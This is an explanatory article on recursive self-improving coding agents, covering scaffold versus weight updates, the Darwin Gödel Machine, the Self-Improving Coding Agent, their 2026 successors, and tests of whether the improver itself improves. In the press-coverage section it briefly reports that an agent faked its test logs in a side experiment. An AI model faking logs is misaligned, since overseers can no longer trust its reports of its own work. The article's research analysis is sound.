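# Recursive self-improving AI systems that spawn sub-agents: what is demonstrated and what remains speculative

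## The parts of a self-improving agent

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains. Researchers apply the term to agents that rewrite their own instructions, models that learn from text they produced, and companies that use their current AI to build the next one. The "intelligence explosion" is the hypothesis that this process would accelerate until AI far exceeded human ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones. It found no study establishing that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

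### A bundle of claims

Popular accounts conflate these things. The German news magazine Der Spiegel (2026, issue 32) wrote that AI algorithms could in future "set their own goals and optimize themselves accordingly", that the AI would learn to learn better, and that its performance could increase dramatically. Companies use similar language. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The phrase referred to a fairly narrow event, in which early versions of the model helped debug its own training run. According to Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, half of those who reacted saw the first step toward a runaway machine and the other half saw an ordinary productivity story.

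Potarazu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a column for The American Bazaar, put three more things within a few lines of each other: AI that writes most of a company's code, AI that delegates work to other agents, and the prospect of an AI that acquires a will of its own as it improves. (The same column does say that people still set the goals and evaluate the results.)

The idea of a recursively self-improving AI that spawns sub-agents combines at least six claims: the AI writes program code, it changes its own code or weights, it starts other agents, it picks its own goals, each change makes it better at making the next one, and the changes come faster and faster. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, an agent can start a hundred copies of itself without gaining any new abilities, and a company can have AI write nearly all its code while its engineers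 make every important decision about the next model. Readers need to know what an agent consists of to tell which of these claims an experiment supports.

### Model, scaffold and context

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. The computation uses billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model can do. Training sets these weights. A training program shows the model a passage, compares its prediction with the words that actually follow, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. Later stages of training reward answers that pass some check. After training ends, ordinary use doesn't change the weights. Only more training does, and when developers give a finished model more training, they call it fine-tuning.

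The context changes from one use to the next. It is the text the model can see during a session, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and the files it has opened. When the session ends, the context is lost unless something outside the model saves part of it.

A model called once with a question returns an answer and does nothing else. Engineers make it an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold (many papers write "harness"). To fix a bug, for example, the scaffold's control code sends the model a prompt and a bug report. The model returns a request to open a file, and the code opens it and adds its text to the context. The model then returns an edit, and the code applies it, runs the tests and sends back the error messages. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the code reaches a limit. A memory file may carry notes over to the next session. Everything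 except the model is ordinary text and program code, which both people and the agent can edit. An agent can therefore get better at its job without a new model, as Wang (2026) pointed out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* It may learn to choose the right tool, or to check that a task is finished.

A sub-agent is a new session that an agent starts for part of its task. It works in its own context and sends back a result, so the parent's context does not fill up with the details. However, Jiang (2026) noted in *PILOT in the Loop* that the parent typically cannot redirect a sub-agent once it is running. Sub-agents often run on the same weights as the parent. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) described today's agents as multiple instances running on the same training, and doubted that such a group supplies the variety of input that improvement needs.

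The word "recursive" causes some of the confusion between spawning and improving. In programming, a recursive function calls itself, and an agent that starts copies of itself does something close to that. But a LessWrong post, *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy?*, observed that self-improving AI is recursive in the sense that it modifies itself, which need not involve calling itself.

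### Three kinds of update

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, give the parts a compact notation. The agent at step t is a pair,

Aₜ = (θₜ, Sₜ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and S for the scaffold (Σ in their survey). The scaffold divides further into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The context is deliberately missing from the pair. It affects what the agent does next, often strongly, but the agent discards it at the end of the task, so an agent that notices its own mistake halfway through and corrects it has produced a better answer and remains the same agent. Self-improvement, for Ren and colleagues, means a lasting change to θ or S that comes out of the agent's own activity. This leaves three possibilities:

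| Update | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold only | (θ, Sₜ) | (θ, Sₜ₊₁) |
| Weights only | (θₜ, S) | (θₜ₊₁, S) |
| Both | (θₜ, Sₜ) | (θₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁) |

Scaffold-only updates come closest to an AI literally rewriting itself, because the agent can write the new scaffold through its own actions. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the model stays fixed and the scaffold is a repository of source code, so anyone can read a modification before running it.

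An agent changes its weights less directly. It attempts tasks, and its attempts, scores or critiques become training data. A separate training algorithm then computes the new weights, so neither the agent nor a person edits them individually. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more expensive, with effects on everything the model does, and scaffold updates as quicker and easier to undo.

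Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, changed both how a model divides work and the model's weights. The model proposed ways to divide work among several sessions of itself, tried them, and judged the results. It then used the best arrangements to generate examples for its own fine-tuning, and the tuned version repeated the search. After two such cycles, a model with 27 billion weights performed 1.2 to 1.6 times better per output token (a short piece of text) on four public benchmarks.

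### The loop, and where the idea came from

Nearly all of these systems share one procedure:

1. Propose a change to the agent, usually after looking at where it failed.
2. Run the changed agent on some tasks.
3. Score the result.
4. Keep the change if the score is good enough, otherwise discard it, and start again from whatever was kept.

If J(A) is the score of agent A and A′ is the changed version, the simplest rule for the last step sets Aₜ₊₁ = A′ when J(A′) > J(Aₜ), and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ otherwise. Real systems add steps to this rule. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for such loops, a controller first checks that the candidate runs, and the system also stores failed attempts so that later proposals can draw on them. The improver is whoever or whatever proposes the change, and the evaluator is whatever scores it. The loop works just as well with a human programmer as the improver, and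 it can run for a thousand rounds without the improver getting any better at proposing changes. Wen therefore warns that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback process could run through a whole research enterprise of people, AI agents and automated tests, without any single program that rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a theoretical design for such a program. It may alter any part of itself, including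 the part that searches for alterations, but only after proving mathematically that the change will raise its expected future reward, taking into account all its possible later changes. It must therefore pass up every improvement it cannot prove, and nobody has built a full version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent, replaces the proof with tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the term recursive self-improvement, contributed the idea of a "seed AI", a starting system that could set off the explosion by improving its own intelligence, including its architecture.

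### Who improves, and by what standard

Good, Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky all imagined a system whose improving mechanism is part of the system itself. Many current systems lack that property, and *Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) offers a way to classify them. It starts from a classical scheme in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The scheme alternates between estimating how good the program's current way of acting is and adjusting it to do better. Both the rule for adjusting and the basis for evaluating lie outside the learner. Yuan lets the designer vary both, choosing whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent and whether the standard for measuring the agent is grounded outside it.

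The first dial marks Yuan's boundary between ordinary learning and recursive self-improvement. *RSI-Env* can run at either setting. In its "Self" configuration, the evolving agent is also the improver, and each accepted successor produces the next update. In its "Teacher" configuration, a fixed outside improver works on the evolving agent. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) applies the same rule to an earlier system in which one agent designed another, and does not count it as self-improving because the two agents were separate. The distinction matters in practice because a fixed teacher can produce a long run of gains in the agent without ever improving itself.

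Even in the Self position, part of the improver may stay fixed. If the weights θ are frozen, most of the ability to diagnose recorded failures and devise fixes presumably comes from those weights, and a better scaffold can only make fuller use of that ability.

The second dial concerns the evaluator. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a strict outside standard, consisting of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. Yuan calls a system with an outside standard anchored, uses goal drift for systems whose standard has partly detached from the outside, and calls those where it has detached further fully self-referential. A July survey with the same main title as Wen's, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), makes a similar distinction and adds that improvement against a fixed external evaluator is measurable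 and converges, but that convergence is not guaranteed once the system may also rewrite the criteria.

A system may be able to change much of its own improvement process and still rely on a person to judge the changes. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could modify its own rules of thumb for solving problems, but its success depended heavily on Lenat, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. In Tang's system, by contrast, the model judged its own arrangements during the search, and public benchmarks measured the outcome.

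### Five questions

The distinctions so far come down to five questions that one can put to any system in this field:

1. What changed: the prompt, the tools, the memory, the control code, the weights, or only the answer to one task?
2. Does the gain hold on new tasks, ones that played no part in choosing the change?
3. Whose weights changed, if any did: those of the model that proposed the change, or those of some other model?
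4. Did the improver improve, so that it now makes better changes than it used to?
5. Do the gains accelerate, and do they do so without people?

A hypothetical agent that fixes bugs with a frozen model and can rewrite its own prompt is about as simple as a self-improving agent gets. It solves 20 of 50 practice bugs, reads the records of its failures, and adds an instruction to its prompt to reproduce the bug before editing any file. With the new prompt it solves 26, so the loop keeps the instruction.

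One component of S changed. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) compares several published systems and concludes that readers need a record of which component changed and which evaluation stayed fixed, because "self-improvement" can mean a change to an answer, to a reusable part, or to the mechanism that makes the changes.

It is harder to tell whether the gain is real. Suppose the agent had tried twenty equally good prompts, each with a 40 percent chance of solving any given bug. Their scores would vary around 20 by luck, and the best would average 26 or 27. Keeping that prompt would look like an improvement even though it was no better than the others. Real gains can also be narrow, because a prompt may come to fit the practice bugs. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) measured this for scaffold edits on eight benchmarks, using a method that screens out edits specific to one benchmark.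 Scores rose by up to 14.1 points on the tasks that guided the edits and by up to 4.7 points on five benchmarks that did not guide them. These are best cases and may come from quite different tasks, so their ratio means little. The agent that scored 26 still needs a second test on fifty bugs it has never seen.

On the third question, no model's weights changed in this case. A person who typed the same line into the same prompt would get the same agent. Training did change the weights of GPT-5.3-Codex, and early versions of the model helped the people who ran that training.

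The example is ambiguous on the fourth question. If the agent uses one prompt both for fixing bugs and for revising prompts, then the new line has altered the improver too. The defining question in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. The altered improver may be no better, however, since a rule about reproducing bugs may not help it write prompts. The same survey warns that the best current agent may not be the one that produces the strongest descendants. To test whether the improver has improved, an experimenter would give the old and new versions the same fresh failure records and the same budget, let each write a revised prompt, and compare the resulting agents. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a control in which the original improver stays in place while the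 rest of the system continues to change. If the evolving improver does no better than the original does in this control, revising it has contributed nothing.

If the agent ran for two more rounds and solved 29 bugs, then 30, its gains over the three rounds would be 6, 3 and 1. It would have improved every round, but by less each time. Acceleration would look more like gains of 2, 4 and 8, at the same cost per round and on new tasks, though a test with fifty bugs would soon be too small to show it. Researchers use growth models of an intelligence explosion to study the conditions under which accelerating gains could last. A test for acceleration would also have to account for the people who wrote the loop, chose the fifty bugs, supplied the tests and paid for the computing time. It would also need enough rounds to show a trend. Tang ran two cycles, which allow only one comparison between one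 gain and the next.

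## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Papers on self-rewriting agents often cite two systems from the spring of 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Both change only the scaffold around a frozen model. Newer models now score higher than these systems did, even without self-modification. But the researchers published the edits, costs and disappointing results as well as the main scores, so readers can see what each system changed and how much it helped.

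### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a deliberately simple coding agent, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from 2024, with one prompt and two tools. One tool ran shell commands. The other could display and edit only whole files, so changing a single line with it meant rewriting the entire file.

The researchers tested their agents on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. In SWE-bench, an agent receives the code of an open-source Python project and a real problem report, and it has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of these tasks that people checked for solvability. Polyglot has shorter exercises in six programming languages, and most of the exercises call for writing one file from scratch.

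Each round of the loop makes one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. Find something to fix. OpenAI's o1, a separate model, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and proposes one improvement.
3. Give the proposal to the parent as a programming task. The parent carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on benchmark tasks.
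5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

Choosing a parent works like a weighted lottery. If agent i solves a share αᵢ of its tasks and already has nᵢ working children, its weight is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and its chance of selection is that weight divided by the total for the archive. The first factor favors high scores and the second favors agents that have had few children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight has dropped to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to become parents. Weak agents stay in the draw because a change that lowers the score may still lead somewhere. In the SWE-bench run this happened twice on the way to the best agent: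 at iterations 4 and 56, one of its ancestors scored below its own parent.

In the second step, o1 gets the parent's code and log, along with the hidden tests and their results, which the agent doesn't see. It must propose a single general improvement, written like a user's feature request. Its prompt includes a good deal of advice, such as not to tailor the change to one project, not to force the agent to use a particular tool, and not to write loops that might never end. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could in principle have passed answers into the agent's code. The researchers read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

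The improver has several parts. o1 proposes each change, Claude implements it using the parent's scaffold, and a human-written rule selects which agent to modify next. The agents cannot edit that rule or the way the archive works. Only the parent's scaffold evolves, so a better agent can implement a proposal more skillfully, but the proposals still come from the same o1. Zhang and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose itself, but they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time.

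Testing happens in stages, mainly to limit cost, since running Claude on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. A child agent first tries ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3 percent of children could. A child that passes this check tries fifty more tasks. If it solves over 40 percent of the sixty and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140.

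### What the agent changed in itself

Six patches separate the starting agent from the best one that the SWE-bench run produced:

1. The agent checks its own answer. If its solution is empty or changes only test files, it tries again, up to three attempts in all.
2. The file viewer can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editing tool replaces one exact passage of text. It refuses if the passage is missing or appears more than once.
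4. When a conversation outgrows the context, the model summarizes the older messages, and the agent carries on with the summary and the last two messages.
5. The agent collects up to three acceptable solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model pick the best.
6. Later attempts include the earlier solutions and their test results in the prompt. The test scores now decide which solution wins, and the model only breaks ties.

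Several of these patches included small tests. The starting code already imported a function for breaking ties between candidate solutions, and the fifth patch used it.

The best Polyglot agent ended up with similar features. It makes up to three attempts, with the test results of earlier attempts in the prompt. Its editing tool gained line ranges, text replacement, insertion and an undo command. A later patch corrected how insertion counted lines, and another sorted the test output by programming language so the agent could see which tests had failed and why.

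An experienced programmer would find all of these features familiar, but it is unusual that the agent wrote and installed them itself. None of the patches changed the model's weights, how parents were chosen, or the goal of the search, which was always to solve more benchmark tasks.

### Scores, costs and controls

After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. For Polyglot, the researchers used a cheaper model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to solve the tasks and kept Claude for the self-modification. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were probably no easier than the rest. A gap like the one between 38.0 and 30.7 is expected when researchers use the same tasks to choose the best agent and to score it.

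Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the result was fairly repeatable. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the researchers report one full run. The best publicly available human-built agent using the same Claude model, OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, solved 51.0 percent of the same 200 tasks. The loop started from a much simpler agent and produced one that roughly matched that score.

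To find out which parts of the loop mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran it with pieces missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit handicaps every agent that follows, and the score hardly moved.

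In the second row, the improver stays fixed. That version still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement did not depend on the improver getting better. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence, though not strong evidence, that better coding agents also make better edits to themselves, which the researchers call a key assumption of their design. The full system cost more than twice as much per run as the fixed version (about $22,000 against $10,000), and luck can account for much of the difference between single runs.

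The changes carried over to other models, benchmarks and programming languages, though unevenly. With the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench, o3-mini rose from 23.0 to 33.0 percent on 200 SWE-bench tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. The same scaffold scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on exercises in all of them.

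The evolved scaffold transferred least well to stronger models on Polyglot, where it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Gains of little more than one point are hard to tell from noise, though Zhang and colleagues count these among the improvements that generalize. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the unmodified starting agent scored higher (32.0 percent) than the best agent produced by 80 iterations of self-modification with o3-mini (30.7 percent).

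### A press account beside the paper

The technology site The Decoder covered the Darwin Gödel Machine in a short, mostly careful article, but some of its phrases suggest a different system from the one in the paper.

| The Decoder | What Zhang and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| The framework is "designed to evolve on its own" | No person intervened in the edits during a run. People wrote the loop, the prompt for o1 and the rule for choosing parents, and they picked the benchmarks. |
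| It works this way "rather than optimizing for fixed objectives" | Scores on a fixed set of tasks largely determined which agents became parents. Weak agents kept a small chance. The researchers list the dependence on a single objective as something future work should remove. |
| It uses "continuous self-modification" | The system made 80 separate attempts at an edit. Each successful one produced a new agent, and the parent stayed in the archive as it was. |
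| An agent "rewrites its own Python code" | This is right about the scaffold. The model's weights never changed, and a second model chose what to rewrite. |
| The method is "still expensive to run" | This is right. |

The second row matters most because a reader who takes it literally will imagine a system that sets its own goals. That is one of the six claims popularly grouped together, and this experiment did not test it.

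Other accounts went further. Nothing in the paper corresponds to the title of Mindplex's *The AI That Rewrites Its Own Soul* (2026). "Soul" would presumably mean the model's weights, which stayed frozen. The magazine's warning about "objective hacking" does have a basis, since an agent faked its test logs in a side experiment. An IEEE Spectrum article by Matthew Hutson, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, accurately describes the procedure, in which one agent is picked and one change is made per round. But the headline presents it as fact that the AI gets better at improving itself, and the paper's only evidence for this is the 11-point difference between two versions of the loop.

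The team's publicity was also bolder than its paper. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by Sakana AI, the Japanese company that took part in the work, suggested that such systems could soon outperform hand-designed ones and that they improve with more computing power. On the first claim, the paper leaves open whether a longer run would keep producing gains and eventually surpass the best commercial agents, which were still ahead.

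### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, by Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison, described a simpler loop a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared. Their system also keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always makes the next edit. That agent reviews the archived results, then chooses and implements an improvement itself, without a separate model to select the change. Earlier systems had done parts of this. Gödel Agent, for instance, changes its own functions while running, a technique that Ren and colleagues identify as monkey patching. But it had special tools for altering small parts of itself, and its designers tested it on language and mathematics questions. The system Robeyns and colleagues built was a general coding agent that could edit its whole codebase.

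It started much better equipped than the Darwin Gödel Machine. It already had several sub-agents, including one for coding and one for reasoning. It also had a separate "overseer" model that checked on progress every 30 seconds and could stop a stuck agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran most of the system, and o3-mini ran the reasoning sub-agent.

"Best" here did not mean only the highest benchmark score. With p as the score between 0 and 1, and cost and time measured per problem, the researchers ranked agents by

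U = 0.5 p + 0.25 (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, time/300 s)),

and halved U on any problem that hit the five-minute limit. Under this formula, cutting the time per problem from 130 to 65 seconds is worth as much as an extra 11 percentage points on the benchmarks.

Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the score on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 percent to a high of 53. The rise was uneven, with scores of 38 percent after four iterations, 27 after eight, 47 after nine, 27 after thirteen, 53 after fourteen, and 51 for the final agent. On 50 tasks, luck alone can easily move a score near 50 percent by seven points, so the best of the sixteen scores somewhat overstates the system's performance, but the overall rise is far too large to be luck.

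Its edits resembled those of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The starting agent could only overwrite files, and it soon wrote itself tools for editing by line range or by diff. At the ninth iteration it added a tool that parses Python code to find where a name is defined. The researchers warn that their time limit probably lowered the initial score of 17 percent and that much of the early gain came from faster editing, so some of the improvement came from finishing in time.

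Elsewhere the agent gained little. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, it went from 65 to 71 percent, which is three more problems out of 50. In a separate experiment on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the loop produced almost no improvement. On its own, o3-mini scored 87 percent on AIME and 79 percent on GPQA, while the full agent system averaged 76 percent across the two. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. The researchers suspect that the reasoning aids the agent added to itself interrupted o3-mini's reasoning, which would have gone better without them.

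The agent also had trouble coming up with good ideas. Early proposals shaped later ones, so if the agent started with something minor, such as keeping recently opened files in memory, it tended to keep proposing variations of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive addresses the same problem by letting the search branch off from older agents. This may partly explain why the full system beat the version that always used the best agent.

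### Why a frozen model can gain so much

A change of scaffold can more than double a score without any change to the model, and the transfer experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests why. This newer model scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench in the plain starting scaffold, no better than its predecessor, and 59.5 percent in the evolved scaffold. Because the model itself did not change, the ability to solve the extra tasks must already have been in its weights, and the plain scaffold failed to make use of it.

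A scaffold can waste a model's ability in many ways. If a tool can only replace whole files, a model may find the right one-line fix but damage the rest of the file while copying it out, or run out of time. If a long session overflows the context, the attempt ends even if the model was close to a solution. Fixing such faults yields a one-time gain, and once the editing tool works properly, further improvements to it help less and less.

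Making several attempts works differently. Suppose the model has a probability p of solving a task on one try. If k tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each try, three independent tries have about a 66 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution. An agent that can recognize the correct solution then succeeds more than twice as often, although the model is no more capable. If the agent picks among the three at random, its success rate stays at 30 percent. The gain depends on how well the agent checks its solutions, and in practice it is smaller than this calculation suggests, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason and a project's existing tests catch only some of the mistakes. Three tries also cost about three times as much per task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge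 that their stronger agents were generally more expensive to run.

This also explains why the loops gained little on some benchmarks. On AIME and GPQA, o3-mini needed no files, tools or long sessions, so its scaffold could waste little of its ability. The same may be true of Claude on Polyglot's short exercises. A scaffold can at most bring out what the model can already do with good tools and enough attempts, and that limit depends on the model's weights.

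Phil Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how the developers of Cline, a coding agent, manually raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks from 47 to 57 percent by studying failures and changing the scaffold. A few months later, an agent applied the same method in a run that took 17 hours and cost about $50. With Kimi K3 as the model, the number of solved tasks rose from 69 to 79 out of 89. The edits improved how the agent retried failed steps, detected when it was repeating itself without progress, and handled running programs. Schmid calls this bounded self-improvement because there was no evidence that the updated agent was better at finding the next change.

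### The successors of 2026

The 2025 scores were soon out of date. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November 2026, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive newer model, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold. The agent solved 64.0 percent of a sample from SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 50.0 percent on a different sample after 80 iterations, at a cost of $22,000.

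The same study reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with this model on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to the older benchmark. The score rose from 60.0 to 86.7 percent, and a run cost about $45 and took 43 hours. The original run cost nearly 500 times as much, but it also made 80 modifications, compared with roughly 25 in the new one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that judges an agent by how well its descendants score, reached 88.3 percent.

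The gains were impressive on the tasks that steered the search, but almost none carried over to other benchmarks. On the sample from SWE-bench Verified, the agent evolved by the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 63.3 percent, slightly below its starting score, and on Polyglot it fell from 64.0 to 62.7. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained about one point on each. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but none on Polyglot. The 2025 loop's gains had transferred better, perhaps because its weaker model benefited more from basic repairs that help with any coding task.

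The researchers' own system, ELITE, does not use benchmark scores to choose changes. In each round, the model proposes seven improvements and implements each one separately, starting from the same parent agent. It then reads the seven resulting programs and combines the compatible changes into a single new agent. Automatic checks confirm only that this agent runs properly. ELITE scored 85.6 percent on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below its rivals, but it also scored 73.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3 percent on Polyglot, and cost about $8 per run. In one variant, the researchers tested the seven modified agents on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the one that scored highest. This raised the Pro score to 91.7 percent but lowered the Verified and Polyglot scores to 70.0 and 62.0 percent. The variant was run only once, but the result fits the suspicion that selecting agents by score mainly improves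 performance on the benchmark used for selection.

Selection by score does not always have this effect. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept benchmark scores but changed the evidence used for each edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases an edit on one failed task. Their system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare two agents from different branches of the archive on the same task to see how their approaches differed. Using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough for a research group to run on its own hardware, the system raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8 to about 93 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 percent with the same number of tests and edits. Without the comparisons between branches, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 74.6 percent.

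The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot also raised scores on benchmarks that were not used to evolve it, from 16.7 to 26.7 percent on a sample of SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7 to 55.0 percent on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, it solved 96.9 percent of the full Polyglot benchmark. Liu and colleagues caution that they could do only a few repeat runs and that the models' training data may have included some of the public test material.

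The main results side by side, all with frozen models:

| System | Model | Tasks | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% |
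| Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 88.3% |
| ELITE (2026) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% |
| ELITE (2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 71.7% | 83.3% |

Only the three rows that share a model, a starting agent and a set of tasks allow a direct comparison of methods. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scores show how much the model matters. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a paper from October 2026, lists the machine's originally reported score as 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a different model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the machine reached 73.3 percent on a 60-task sample of the same benchmark, starting from an agent that already scored 68.3 percent.

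Other groups let agents rewrite the whole scaffold. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol edit all the source code that runs it, including its prompt and tools. A fixed layer underneath calls the model, executes commands and records what happened. Live-SWE-agent starts with only a command line and writes new tools while it works on a task. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), this raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6 to 75.4 percent.

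Scaffold editing can still improve an agent that uses a strong recent model. The best available test is the last row of the table, where ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The gain was 11.7 points, much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30 points in 2025, but the starting agent had fewer failures to eliminate. ELITE eliminated 41 percent of them, compared with 38 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the other two benchmarks, the agent gained 8 and 6 points, which eliminated between a fifth and about a quarter of its failures.

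The gains tend to come early. After one ELITE run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers tested all seven children of the first successful round. One edit had broken its agent almost completely, leaving it at 3.3 percent. Each of the other six had raised the score from 60.0 percent to between 76.7 and 83.3 percent. Since six edits each added about twenty points, the starting scaffold was probably limiting the model in some obvious way. The combined descendant scored 81.7 percent, and the four accepted updates that followed added 5 points in total.

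## Whether the improver itself gets better

A self-improvement loop is recursive only if its later rounds benefit from a better improver. The agents in the previous section got better at fixing bugs, but few of the experiments tested whether they also got better at improving agents.

### Repetition and recursion

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of a self-improvement loop as

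Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ),

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback and I is the improver. If I stays the same in every round, the loop is repeated optimization. If the loop also changes I, it may be recursive, provided that the new improver does the job better than the old one.

It is hard to tell from the scores whether the improver itself is getting better. Suppose an agent initially solves 200 of 1,000 bugs. A fixed improver might remove 20 percent of the remaining failures each round, while one that gets better might remove 20, 25, 30 and then 35 percent.

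| Round | Fixed improver: newly solved | Total | Improving improver: newly solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 360 | 160 | 360 |
| 2 | 128 | 488 | 160 | 520 |
| 3 | 102 | 590 | 144 | 664 |
| 4 | 82 | 672 | 118 | 782 |

By the fourth round, the second improver is nearly twice as good as it was at the start, but its gains are shrinking too because fewer failures are left to remove. Growing gains wouldn't show that an improver had got better either, since a fixed improver may reach a version of the agent that is easier to improve. A direct test is to run the improver's original and fourth-round versions on the original agent for one round each. The original version adds 160 solved bugs and the fourth-round version adds 280.

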